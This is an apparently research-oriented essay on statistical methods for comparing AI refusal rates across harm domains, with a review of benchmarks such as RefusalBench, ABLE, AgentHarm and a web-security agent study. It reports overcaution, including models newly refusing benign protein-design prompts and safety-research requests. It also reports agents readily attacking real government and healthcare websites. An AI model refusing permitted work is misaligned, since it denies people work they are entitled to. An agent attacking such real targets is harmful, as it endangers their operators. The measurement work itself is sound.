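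McNemar's test can also compare two models on the same prompts. Weidener and colleagues matched 703 responses from Claude Opus 4.6 with 703 from Opus 4.7 by prompt and run number. Only Opus 4.7 refused in 112 pairs, and only Opus 4.6 refused in one. The test statistic is 110²/113, or 107.08, which is very strong evidence of a change if the 703 comparisons are independent. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, only three responses changed in each direction, so random variation between runs can't explain the increase in refusals.

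But the comparisons aren't independent, because each prompt supplies five of them and repeated runs usually give the same result. The runs are also paired arbitrarily, since the first run of one model has no connection to the first run of the other.

Counting each prompt once is safer. Weidener and colleagues also recorded whether each model refused a prompt in most of its runs. By this measure, 23 prompts changed from answered to refused, and none changed the other way. If all 23 had changed in all five runs, there would be 115 changed responses, close to the 112 observed, so the 112 changes amount to about 23 pieces of evidence.

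The conclusion still holds, because the chance that 23 coin tosses all land the same way is 2 × 0.5²³, or about one in four million. The 23 prompts also come from 23 different triples, so no single task or protein accounts for several of them.

Opus 4.7 newly refused 23 prompts: 21 of the 47 benign prompts and two borderline ones, although the paper's discussion calls all 23 benign. The test can't show whether the model or its filter changed.

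A majority vote discards some information. With five runs per prompt, a rise from two refusals to three counts as a change, but a rise from three to five doesn't. Researchers can keep this information by calculating each prompt's refusal rate under both models and averaging the differences, with the prompt still as the unit of analysis.

### Two domains

The same approach works for comparing domains. For each pair, researchers subtract the benign prompt's refusal rate from the harmful prompt's. Let $\bar d_A$ and $\bar d_B$ be the averages of these differences in domains A and B. The difference in differences and its 95% confidence interval are then

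$$(\bar d_A-\bar d_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs in each domain.

Suppose that harm raises refusals by 50 points in 100 biology pairs, as above, and by 35 points in 100 fraud pairs, with standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.60. Both rises are highly significant, but the difference between them is 15 points with an interval from about −1 to 31, so the data don't establish that the model is more responsive to harm in biology.

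Only a test of the difference between domains can support a claim that they differ. A common mistake is to test each domain separately and conclude that they differ because one result is significant and the other isn't. With only ten fraud pairs, the rise for fraud might well miss significance even if it were as large as the rise for biology.

Economists who use difference-in-differences to study a policy assume that two regions would have followed parallel paths without the policy. The equivalent assumption for refusals is that the edits that turn benign prompts into harmful ones would have shifted refusals equally in both domains if they had added no harm. The edits must also add the same amount of harm in both domains, and the grader must be equally accurate in both.

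Researchers can partly check the first assumption with placebo pairs, which use the same kind of edit but keep both versions harmless. For example, they could replace one harmless protein with another in biology and one public company with another in fraud. If the difference in differences for these pairs clearly differs from zero, the edits themselves affect refusals differently in the two domains.

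### Percentage points or odds?

Even when these assumptions hold, the comparison can depend on the scale. In this invented example, two reasonable scales rank the domains in opposite order:

| | Biology | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 90% | 60% |
| Benign prompts refused | 30% | 5% |
| Rise in percentage points | 60 | 55 |
| Rise in log-odds | 3.04 | 3.35 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds (refusals divided by other responses). For biology, the odds rise from 3/7 to 9, a factor of 21, so the log-odds rise by ln(21), or 3.04. For fraud, the odds rise by a factor of 28.5. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts about as much as one from 50% to 68%.

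Researchers should choose a scale based on what they want to know. Percentage points show how many more requests a model refuses, which matters to users and to people worried about misuse. Log-odds are more natural for studying how a model decides, if harm adds a fixed amount to some internal tendency to refuse. A model that already refuses most benign biology prompts can't show a large rise in percentage points, however strongly it reacts to harm.

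Researchers should choose the main scale before seeing the results and report all four refusal rates, so that readers can redo the comparison on another scale. If a model refuses more harmful prompts *and* fewer benign ones in biology than in fraud, the rise is larger in biology on every scale that preserves the order of the rates. In the example, the model refuses more of both kinds in biology, so which domain has the larger rise depends on the scale.

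### Ceilings and floors

The problem is worst when a refusal rate is 0% or 100%, because the log-odds are then infinite. A common fix is to add half a response to each count, but this makes the result depend heavily on the size of the test.

In RefusalBench, the choice of scale changes which of two models shows the larger rise in refusals from benign to dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of benign prompts and 81.7% of dual-use ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.3% and 100%. Grok's rise is larger in percentage points, at 79 against 68. Sonnet's is larger in log-odds, at 6.9 against 4.9, with half a response added to each count. If each prompt counts once instead of five times, Sonnet's lead shrinks to 5.3 against 4.6. Weidener and colleagues call Grok the best discriminator in their panel, which is true in percentage points but not in log-odds.

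A ceiling also hides differences between domains. A model that refuses every harmful prompt in both biology and fraud may still be much closer to answering in one domain than in the other. Any difference in differences then comes only from the benign prompts.

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how often models gave substantive help with harmful requests in seven domains, using 20 scenarios per domain and three runs per scenario. Four of the five closed commercial models gave no such help in four of the domains. Because of this floor effect, the results can't rank those domains for these models or show that the true rates are equal. Zero out of 60 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to 6% if the runs are independent, and up to 16% if there are effectively only 20 observations.

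Researchers can reduce both problems by including prompts of intermediate severity. They should choose these with pilot models that aren't part of the comparison.

### Youden's J

The rise in refusals from benign to harmful prompts has another name in medicine. Youden's J measures how well a diagnostic test separates sick people from healthy ones:

$$J = \text{share of sick people who test positive} - \text{share of healthy people who test positive}$$

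For refusals, the "sick" group is the set of prompts that a model should refuse, which statisticians call the positive class. J is 1 for a model that refuses all of these prompts and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often. When the two groups form matched pairs, J is the average paired difference, and the difference in differences is one domain's J minus the other's.

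J fell from 0.667 in Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.234 in Claude Opus 4.7. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the whole drop came from more refusals of benign prompts.

However, J depends on which prompts are used as the positive class. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 3.8% of benign prompts, 17.0% of dual-use prompts and 96.0% of the positive controls. Its J is 0.132 with the dual-use prompts as the positive class, which ranks it eighth among the 19 models, and 0.922 with the positive controls, which ranks it second. The same change raises Nemotron 3 Super's J from 0.064 to 0.889.

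Weidener and colleagues report both versions and recommend that researchers always state which one they use. Stating the version is even more important when comparing domains. If a benchmark used blatant requests in biology and ambiguous ones in fraud, a model like Gemini could appear 79 points more responsive in biology even if it treated the two domains identically.

J also weights both kinds of error equally. A model that refuses 95% of harmful and 35% of benign prompts has the same J, 0.6, as one that refuses 65% and 5%. The operator of a public service where nearly all requests are harmless might prefer the second model, while someone worried about a rare catastrophe might prefer the first.

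The published confidence intervals for J contain two errors with opposite effects. Weidener and colleagues treat the benign and dual-use rates as independent, although the prompts come from the same triples. This makes the intervals too wide if a model tends to refuse the same tasks at both levels. They also treat repeated runs as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow, by a factor of up to 2.2 for five runs. The second error is probably larger for most models.

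### Which observations are independent?

The five runs of one prompt form a cluster, a group of observations that resemble each other. All the responses from one model also form a cluster. Which clusters matter most depends on the comparison.

To compare providers, Weidener and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of refusal from several features at once. After adjusting for task type and risk tier, they found that the odds of refusal were 21.03 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. They calculated the uncertainty in two ways:

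| Clusters | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 14.6 to 30.3 |
| Models | 5.7 to 77.6 |

The first interval accounts for similarity among responses to the same prompt, but treats different models' responses as separate evidence about providers. The second accounts for similarity among each model's responses. It is much wider because the analysis has 12,684 responses but only 18 models, four of them from Anthropic. Weidener and colleagues rightly call it the more honest interval. Even the second interval may be too narrow, because the four Anthropic models probably share a filter, and standard methods tend to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters.

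The single odds ratio also doesn't show how widely the ratio varies between tiers. The published refusal rates imply odds ratios of about 5 for benign prompts and 68 for borderline ones. For dual-use prompts the ratio is infinite, because Anthropic's models refused all of them. When Weidener and colleagues left that tier out, the overall ratio fell to 12.91.

In a domain comparison, every model receives prompts from both domains, but each prompt belongs to only one, so the number of different prompts limits the precision. Adding models or runs can't make up for having only 20 fraud scenarios.

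Weidener and colleagues report that prompts account for only 2.2% of the variation in refusals. But their own estimates of the variance between prompts imply a share of 11% or 12% by the usual formula. And even 2.2% matters when 18 models answer each prompt five times. The variance of an average grows by a factor of roughly

$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1 + 89 \times 0.022 \approx 3$$

where $m$ is the number of responses per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The 12,684 responses are then worth only about a third as many independent ones for estimating an average refusal rate.

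Bugaud tested five open models and treated the three runs of each combination of model and scenario as a cluster, which made the confidence intervals about 1.4 times as wide. But all five models answered each scenario, and their answers to the same scenario are probably similar too. Differences between scenarios within a domain accounted for 26% of the variation, and differences between domains accounted for 36%, so confidence intervals for comparisons between domains should be clustered by scenario.

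The differences here would remain under the stricter approach. With the scenario as the unit, the published figures imply that the variance between domains is about 30 times what chance differences between scenarios would produce. But the scenarios weren't matched across domains, so this shows that the sets of prompts differ, possibly because of their wording or severity.

### A model with a domain-by-harm term

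A mixed model can handle both types of cluster at once. It combines fixed effects, such as the average effect of harm, with random effects that vary between pairs or AI models. For a comparison of biology and fraud, let $D$ be 1 for biology and 0 for fraud, and let $H$ be 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for benign ones. The log-odds that AI model $m$ refuses a prompt from pair $i$ are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0+\beta_1 D+\beta_2 H+\beta_3 DH+u_i+v_iH+a_m+b_mDH$$

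The terms have these meanings:

- $\beta_1$ is the difference between biology and fraud for benign prompts.
- $\beta_2$ is the effect of harm in fraud.
- $\beta_3$ is the extra effect of harm in biology, which is the difference in differences in log-odds.
- $u_i$ lets some pairs draw more refusals than others, much as item difficulty does in the Rasch model, and $v_i$ lets the effect of harm vary between pairs.
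- $a_m$ lets some AI models refuse more than others, and $b_m$ lets the difference between domains vary between them.

In the invented example with 90%, 30%, 60% and 5%, $\beta_3$ is 3.04 − 3.35, or about −0.31, if we ignore the random effects. The negative sign means harm raises the log-odds of refusal less in biology, even though it raises the refusal rate by more percentage points. To get results in percentage points, researchers can use the fitted model to predict all four refusal rates and subtract.

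Many analyses include only $u_i$ and $a_m$. Weidener and colleagues fitted such a model and found a variance of 2.70 between AI models and 0.85 between prompts. An AI model one standard deviation above average therefore has about five times the average odds of refusing, and a prompt one standard deviation above average has about two and a half times the average odds of being refused.

Leaving out $v_i$ and $b_m$ can make the interval for $\beta_3$ too narrow. If harm raises refusals strongly in some biology pairs and barely in others, the average depends on which pairs the researchers wrote. A claim about AI models in general also requires $b_m$, since one AI model may be stricter about biology and another about fraud. Researchers studying a single AI model can drop both $a_m$ and $b_m$.

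### How many pairs does a benchmark need?

To estimate the number of pairs in advance, researchers choose the smallest difference in differences that they want to detect, $\delta$, and estimate the standard deviation per pair, $\sigma$. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference of that size at the 5% significance level, the number of pairs per domain is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

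A standard deviation of 0.6 is plausible. If a model refuses 60% of harmful and 20% of benign prompts, independently and with one run each, the standard deviation is 0.63. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the formula gives these numbers:

| Difference to detect | Pairs per domain |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 63 |
| 15 points | 251 |
| 10 points | 564 |
| 5 points | 2,258 |

A benchmark with RefusalBench's 47 triples in each of two domains could reliably detect only differences of about 35 points or more. The size of the smaller domain limits how small a difference the comparison can detect. With 50 biology pairs, even an unlimited number of fraud pairs would leave the smallest detectable difference at about 24 points.

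Repeating runs of the same prompts improves precision less than adding new pairs. Suppose that, of the variance of 0.36, 0.27 comes from lasting differences between pairs and 0.09 from random variation between runs. Five runs per prompt reduce the variance from runs to about 0.02, and the number of pairs needed falls from 251 to about 200. This takes four times as many responses, but it may still be worthwhile if specialists have to write every pair.

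Comparing many domains requires even more pairs. Seven domains give 21 comparisons, and at the 5% level about one of them would look significant by chance. If researchers divide the significance level by 21 to prevent this, they need about 480 pairs per domain to detect a 15-point difference.

### The unequal-variance objection

Economists found a problem that more data can't solve in matched tests of hiring, where researchers send pairs of equally qualified applicants of different races to the same employers. In a Washington study by the Urban Institute, both applicants got the job in 40 of 241 pairs, and neither did in 141. Only the white applicant got it in 46 pairs, and only the black applicant in 14. McNemar's statistic for 46 against 14 is 16.0, which is strong evidence of a difference in treatment.

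Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, argued that such results do not show widespread discrimination. He pointed out that most pairs had equal outcomes and said the remaining gap could arise without any discrimination. He and Siegelman first raised this objection in 1993.

Suppose employers hire anyone whose perceived productivity exceeds a fixed threshold. Researchers can match two groups of applicants on paper qualifications, but employers also respond to qualities that the researchers don't control. These qualities may have the same average in both groups but vary more in one, so that group has more applicants whose other qualities are unusually good or unusually poor. It is hired more often when the matched qualifications are weak, because only applicants with unusually good other qualities get hired, and less often when they are strong, because only those with unusually poor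 ones are rejected. The direction of the gap in hiring rates then depends on how well qualified the researchers made the applicants.

The same can happen with refusals. Suppose a model refuses when its perceived risk exceeds a threshold $c$. For prompts of severity $s$ in domain $d$, perceived risk varies around $s$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_d$, perhaps because of wording that the researchers didn't control. If this variation follows a normal distribution, the refusal rate is

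$$P(\text{refuse}) = \Phi\left(\frac{s-c}{\sigma_d}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Let the standard deviation be 1 in biology and 2 in fraud, with the same threshold in both:

| Invented example | Biology | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Severity one unit below the threshold | 16% | 31% |
| Severity one unit above the threshold | 84% | 69% |

A benchmark with only the milder prompts would suggest that the model is stricter about fraud, and one with only the more severe prompts would suggest that it is stricter about biology, even though its threshold is the same in both domains. Pairing prompts within each domain doesn't remove the problem. If the milder prompts are the benign ones, refusals rise by 68 points in biology and 38 in fraud from the benign prompts to the harmful ones.

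Unequal variance can also hide a real difference. If the model's threshold for fraud were one unit higher, it would refuse 16% of the milder prompts in both domains, even though it is more lenient about fraud.

### Neumark's remedy

*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) shows that researchers can separate the two explanations by varying the applicants' qualifications. Better qualifications on paper change the hiring rate less in a group whose other qualities vary more. The ratio of the effects in the two groups therefore gives the ratio of the standard deviations of those other qualities, and the gap that remains after accounting for this difference shows whether employers value one group less.

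The method assumes that a given qualification raises perceived productivity equally in both groups. Researchers can test this assumption by varying several qualifications. If unequal variance is the only reason the qualifications' effects differ between groups, the effects of education, experience and every other qualification should be smaller in the more variable group by the same factor.

Neumark applied the method to 4,784 applications from an earlier experiment with typically black and typically white names. An ordinary analysis found that black-sounding names reduced the rate of interview requests by about 3 percentage points. After the correction, the effect of race on how employers valued applicants was between 5.4 and 8.6 points. The estimated standard deviation was 15% to 37% higher for black applicants, which had partly hidden the effect. But the correction made the results much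 less precise, raising the standard error from under 1 point to about 4. The difference in standard deviations wasn't statistically significant.

The correction can also weaken a finding. Neumark and Rich applied it to the ten studies that had suitable data in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019). The evidence of discrimination in housing remained, but just over half of the estimates for jobs fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of the lost significance may reflect the method's lower precision, so it doesn't prove that the original findings were wrong.

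For refusals, the equivalent is to include several levels of severity in each domain. Researchers can then convert each refusal rate into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. In the invented example, 16% and 84% in biology become −1 and 1, while 31% and 69% in fraud become −0.5 and 0.5. The same two-unit increase in severity raises the fraud value half as much as the biology value, so perceived risk varies twice as much in fraud as in biology. Both domains reach a 50% refusal rate (a value of 0) at the same severity, so their thresholds are equal.

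Varying the severity of prompts also separates strictness from responsiveness. The severity at which a model starts refusing half of the prompts shows how strict it is, and the steepness of the rise in refusals shows how responsive it is. Neumark regards the effect of unequal variance in hiring tests as largely an artefact of giving all applicants similar qualifications. In refusal tests, unequal variance also matters in practice, because a model whose perception of risk varies a lot will refuse many mild requests and answer many severe ones.

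Neumark's assumption is harder to defend for refusals than for hiring because it requires a one-unit step in severity to mean the same in biology and fraud, so researchers again need a common scale of danger. They can partly test the assumption by varying several features that make requests more dangerous, such as the number of potential victims and the amount of detail requested. If one feature has half as much effect in fraud as in biology and another has twice as much, unequal variance alone can't explain both differences.

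A threshold model with a separate threshold and standard deviation for each domain will fit any two refusal rates exactly, so testing the model requires at least three levels of severity per domain. In RefusalBench, for example, GPT-5.5 refused fewer borderline prompts than benign ones. This dip may be chance, but if it is real, no single threshold on RefusalBench's risk scale can explain GPT-5.5's refusals.

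## What have comparisons across domains found so far?

Studies that cover many harm domains use few of the controls described so far, and the better-controlled studies each cover a single domain. Most claims about differences between domains therefore come from comparing separate studies that used different prompts, tools and access paths.

### SORRY-Bench and AgentHarm

SORRY-Bench has the most detailed results by category, though its 56 models date from 2024 or earlier. On average, the models helped with less than half of the requests in 36 of the 44 categories. They refused most often in three categories, harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, where they helped with 9% to 11% of requests on average. At the other extreme, most models readily gave legal advice.

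These averages are less precise than a sample of 56 models suggests, because every model received the same ten prompts per category. The gap between harassment and legal advice is too large for one odd prompt to explain, but the two categories aren't equally dangerous. As Xie and colleagues acknowledge, some developers may be happy for their models to give legal advice. SORRY-Bench also has no benign counterparts, so it can't show whether a model refuses only the harmful requests in a category or anything on the subject.

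Comparing two models within one category is safer than comparing categories, since both models receive the same prompts. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all the legal-advice requests that most other models answered. Earlier GPT models rejected most requests for advice on adult content, while GPT-4o answered most of them. The wording of the prompts can't explain these differences unless the models react to it differently.

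Xie and colleagues link GPT-4o's change to a policy OpenAI published in May 2024, which allows discussion of adult topics but rules out erotica. GPT-4o still refused every request for explicit sexual content. SORRY-Bench is therefore fairly good evidence that different models are strict about different things and that developers' policies are part of the reason, but it is weak evidence about which domains models treat most strictly when requests are equally dangerous.

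Its results also go out of date quickly. Llama 3 70B answered 35% of unsafe requests, up from 12% for Llama 2 70B. Gemini 1.5 answered 7%, down from 33% for Gemini Pro.

AgentHarm's 11 categories include cybercrime but not biology. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that both performance and refusals vary by category. However, the chart they cite covers only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and it shows only harm scores, which depend on both a model's willingness to comply and its ability to do the task.

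The chart is probably weak evidence about refusals. In it, GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-4o mini in almost every category, yet on ordinary harmful requests GPT-4o mini had the higher overall score, 62.5% against 48.4%. Since the categories are equally large, these results can hardly come from the same runs. The chart almost certainly comes from a separate test with prompts designed to suppress refusals, so the differences between categories mostly reflect how well the models could do the tasks.

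Researchers could use AgentHarm's benign twins to correct for ability within each category. But the public test set has too few tasks per category to rank all 11. If the categories are equally represented, each has only 24 tasks, and these are variants of about six basic tasks.

### Cybersecurity agents

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports the much-repeated finding that six of eight leading models almost never refuse to attack websites. The result is for only one of several settings, but neither the abstract nor the coverage by the technology news site TechInformed mentions this.

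Jones and colleagues argue that agents should always refuse offensive security work against four kinds of target: government, healthcare, power grids and transport. They tested agents in three main settings connected with these sectors:

- In the first, the agent had to attack a bare dummy site on the tester's own computer, which appeared under the address of a real website. The task was harmless, but an agent could only find this out by looking.
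- The second used real websites, into which the researchers had inserted pages with the same weaknesses.
- In the third, the agent had to examine a real website and plan a security assessment without attacking anything.

These are the refusal rates:

| Model | Dummy site | Real site | Planning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
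| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |

The "six of eight" are the models with 5% or less in the middle column. Five of the eight refused at least 85% of the dummy-site tasks, so the same study could also support the claim that most models refuse nearly all such work.

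Seven of the eight models refused the harmless version more often than the version they should have refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused the harmless version and never refused the other, which gives it a Youden's J of −1, the lowest possible value.

This doesn't mean that real danger made the models more willing, because the agents' instructions seem to have changed along with the setting. When Jones and colleagues asked models why they had gone ahead, the models often cited wording in those instructions. A less likely explanation is that the models mistook the real sites for test sites. When the researchers stopped Claude Opus 4.5 after its first look at the site and asked what the site was, it recognised a real website 85% of the time.

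Agents examined their target and then refused, as Jones and colleagues want, in only 18 of the 800 runs on real sites. Refusing based on a hospital's web address alone is arguably reasonable, because an agent can't easily verify who owns a server. If so, the refusals on dummy sites aren't mistakes, but the low refusal rates on real sites are even harder to defend.

The study controls for ability better than most. Jones and colleagues ran the dummy-site tasks openly on a local address to measure how many weaknesses each agent could find. They then multiplied this success rate by the share of tasks the agent accepted under the real address, and called the result "utility". Nemotron accepted 97% of the tasks but had a utility of 2%, so it could do almost none of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 87% and had a utility of 74%, which implies a success rate of about 85%.

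### Protein design and other biology tasks

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* tests whether agents can use specialised biology software to redesign a viral protein in ways that would make the virus more harmful. In an early abstract, three of six models refused every task. In the larger, current version (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), seven of 15 models refused all nine tasks. All seven were from Anthropic or OpenAI: Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2.

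The nine tasks range from easy lookups, such as finding a protein's structure in a public database or naming suitable design software, to hard design work. The strongest models that took part got full marks on both of these lookups in all ten runs. The seven refusing models turned down the easy lookups as well as the hard design work, so difficulty is unlikely to explain their refusals.

Other models were more selective. Grok 4 refused to plan the whole workflow but attempted the eight individual steps.

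Cai and colleagues attribute the refusals to content filtering in one passage and "presumably" to deliberate safety choices by developers in another. Both can be true, since using a filter is also a developer's choice, but a refusal is evidence about the model's judgement only if it came from the model rather than a filter.

A test by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind ABLE, suggests how much filters matter. In April 2026 it ran ABLE and other biology tests on an unreleased model with the provider's biology filter switched off, and reported strong performance. The model evidently didn't refuse everything, but it might have refused less than the earlier models even with the filter on.

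ABLE has no harmless version of its tasks, so it can't show whether the seven models would have refused the same work on a protein from baker's yeast. RefusalBench suggests that some might have, because Anthropic's models often refused its benign protein-design prompts.

ABLE also shows how a failure to start can resemble a refusal. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped without using any tools. When generating new versions of the protein, DeepSeek averaged 0.29 over all runs and 0.97 over those it didn't stop early, which implies that it stopped early in about seven of ten runs. Cai and colleagues report these cases separately, but a cruder grader might have counted them as refusals.

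Refusals vary just as much within biology. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, gave eight models three laboratory-related tasks and compared their scores with those of human experts:

| Task | Average human score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments for assembly | 0.33 | Three models refused more than half |
| Disguising DNA from the safety checks on orders | 0.22 | Three models refused all, and a fourth over 90% |
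| Writing a script for a laboratory robot | 0.20 | Only GPT-5.4 refused any |

Claude Opus 4.6 refused every request for the second task and none for the third. Its refusal rate on a biology benchmark could therefore be almost anything, depending on the mix of tasks.

How hard the tasks were for people doesn't explain this pattern, since the robot script was hardest for the experts and drew the fewest refusals. But the models did worst on disguising DNA, which was also the most dangerous task. With only three tasks, Liu and colleagues can't separate the effect of danger from the effect of difficulty for the models, although danger seems the more natural explanation.

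The 16 configurations in BioSecBench-Refusal refused between 7% and 74% of routine, harmless biology tasks, and between 1% and 62% of tasks with a concealed hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary of the study, adds that in most configurations the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did. It also reports that the excess of refusals on routine work grew with the task's biosafety level, which ranges from organisms that need only basic precautions to those that need high containment. One would expect this pattern if filters react to the names and vocabulary of dangerous organisms, though experts may also see more real risk in the tasks at higher levels.

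### Which controls does each study have?

The table compares the main studies of refusals in particular domains. "Positive control" here means a set of prompts included because a model should refuse them.

| Study | Domains | Pairing | Difficulty control | Cue control | Negative control | Positive control | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (SORRY-Bench) | 44 categories | None | None | All commands, plus 20 kinds of rewrite | None | No separate set | 2024 or earlier |
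| Andriushchenko and colleagues (AgentHarm) | 11 categories | Benign twins | Benign twins | None | Benign twins | No separate set | 2024 or earlier |
| Campbell and colleagues | Cybersecurity | None | None | None | All prompts are from defenders | None | 2024 |
| Jones and colleagues | Web security | Same weaknesses on dummy and real sites | Success on dummy sites | Real web address in both | Dummy sites | Real sites in four sectors | 2025 to early 2026 |
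| Cai and colleagues (ABLE) | Protein design | None | Human scores on three of nine tasks | None | None | No separate set | 2025 |
| Liu and colleagues (ABC-Bench) | Biology | None | Human scores on all tasks | None | Robot task, in part | No separate set | 2025 to early 2026 |
| Wintermute and colleagues (BioSecBench-Refusal) | Biology | Two sets, not matched one to one | Unclear | Hazardous tasks avoid alarming words, routine ones don't | Routine tasks | 46 tasks with a concealed hazard | Up to mid-2026 |
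| Weidener and colleagues (RefusalBench) | Protein design | Triples | Same kind of task, difficulty not measured | Checks of length and vocabulary | Five scripting triples | 15 prompts | Up to May 2026 |
| Forum experiment on stated purpose | One rewriting task | Same item with and without the phrase | Identical items | None | None | None | 2024 to 2025 |

The table includes studies whether or not their controls worked. The web-security study used real websites as a positive control, and six of the eight models failed it. In RefusalBench, several models failed the scripting control.

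AgentHarm comes closest to a controlled comparison of several domains, but the benign versions of its harmful tasks also leave out the alarming words and suspicious tools. A search found no 2026 benchmark that combines matched pairs, difficulty control and several harm domains.

Two recent prompt collections have pairs in many domains but no apparent control for difficulty. Son and colleagues' final sets include only seven pairs on self-harm and six on weapons or physical harm. *The Safety Operator* (2026) adds 200 pairs written by Claude Opus 4.6 to 100 existing pairs from JailbreakBench, an earlier set of harmful and harmless requests.

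*The Safety Operator* controls surface cues better than AgentHarm because each harmless prompt shares sensitive keywords with its harmful partner. However, the new pairs are spread unevenly across ten categories, with 46 on fraud and six on self-harm. If the per-pair difference in refusals had a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±17 percentage points for fraud and ±48 for self-harm. Some of the harmless prompts are also borderline, so refusing them isn't always a clear mistake.

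### Are models stricter about biology than about cybersecurity?

The most direct evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were tested in both ABLE and the web-security study. All three refused every protein-design task. They appear stricter about biology by 100, 100 and 38 percentage points respectively when compared with their refusal rates on real websites, but by only 0, 15 and 0 points when compared with their rates on dummy sites.

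One remaining confound is how the models were accessed. Content filters seem to have produced the biology refusals, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave reasons for refusing to attack the dummy sites, such as a US law against computer fraud. The comparison may therefore be between a provider's biology filter and a model's own responses to hacking requests.

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 150 natural cybersecurity requests and distinguishes refusals written by the model from blocks by the provider. Testers could separate the two across domains if both domains being compared had data like these.

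Severity is another confound. Helping to make a virus more dangerous could have far worse consequences than attacking one website, even a hospital's, so a model with the same threshold for danger in both domains should refuse more of the ABLE tasks. The studies' agents also ran in different software and received different instructions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro refuses biology prompts more often than attacks on real websites, but the size of the gap depends on which biology prompts a tester uses. In RefusalBench, it refused 17% of the dual-use biology prompts and 96% of the blatant ones, compared with 5% or less of the website attacks.

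Comparing responsiveness instead doesn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 answered the RefusalBench prompts almost exactly as Opus 4.6 did, so its Youden's J in biology was about 0.67. In web security, it refused 85% of the time on dummy sites and 0% on real ones, for a J of −0.85. J is therefore about 1.52 higher in biology, but this gap doesn't measure the effect of domain, because the biology prompts in each triple differ mainly in the protein, while the two web-security settings appear to differ in their instructions as well as in harm.

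The claim also doesn't hold for every model. Llama 3.3 70B refused almost none of the requests in RefusalBench, even the blatant ones, but it refused 6.6% of the prompts from student cyber defenders. Some of those refusals are probably grading errors, but nothing suggests that this model is stricter about biology than about cybersecurity.

The evidence suggests that several Anthropic and OpenAI products from 2025 refused dangerous protein-design requests more consistently than requests to attack websites. It doesn't show that the models themselves were stricter, or that the gap would remain if the requests were equally severe. The gap may have changed since then, because providers now filter cybersecurity requests too. For example, Claude Opus 5 refused a large share of GlobeBench items, and nearly all of these refusals were provider blocks that cited cyber content.

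### Do models refuse AI safety research more than comparable work?

AI safety researchers often ask for material that looks bad out of context, such as examples of deceptive answers or harmful requests for testing a filter. A high refusal rate for such work could be due to this content rather than the field itself.

There is much less evidence on this claim, because none of the benchmarks in the table treats AI safety research as a domain. The forum experiment comes closest. Adding "for AI safety research" to its test items made two of the four models refuse more often. The items were otherwise identical, so differences in difficulty or harmful content can't explain the rise.

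But the experiment didn't try other purposes, such as "for a marketing study" or "for a history lesson". The models may refuse more often when any justification is attached to harmful text. In the competition data, models refused nearly twice as often when a prompt mentioned authorisation, which is consistent with this explanation, although those prompts also differed in other ways. The experiment therefore supports conclusions only about the one phrase, one unusual task and two older models it tested.

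BioSecBench-Refusal makes a different comparison, between doing a task and assessing its risk. In a second version of the test, the agents had to judge whether someone should accept or refuse each biology task, instead of doing it. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks in both versions, so it apparently treated safety assessment the same as ordinary biology.

The model's own refusals aren't comparable between the two versions. LatchBio reports that they rose from 4% to 20% of routine tasks, but in the second version a "refusal" is a verdict that someone should decline the task. An agent that gives this verdict has done the safety assessment, even if its conclusion is too cautious.

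This result concerns the assessment of biological risks, which is only loosely related to most AI safety research. A closer comparison would use equally alarming material from two fields. For example, researchers could ask a model to write scam messages for testing a spam filter and harmful requests for testing another model's refusals. If the two tasks were equally difficult and dangerous and the model refused only the second, the field would be a plausible cause of the refusal.
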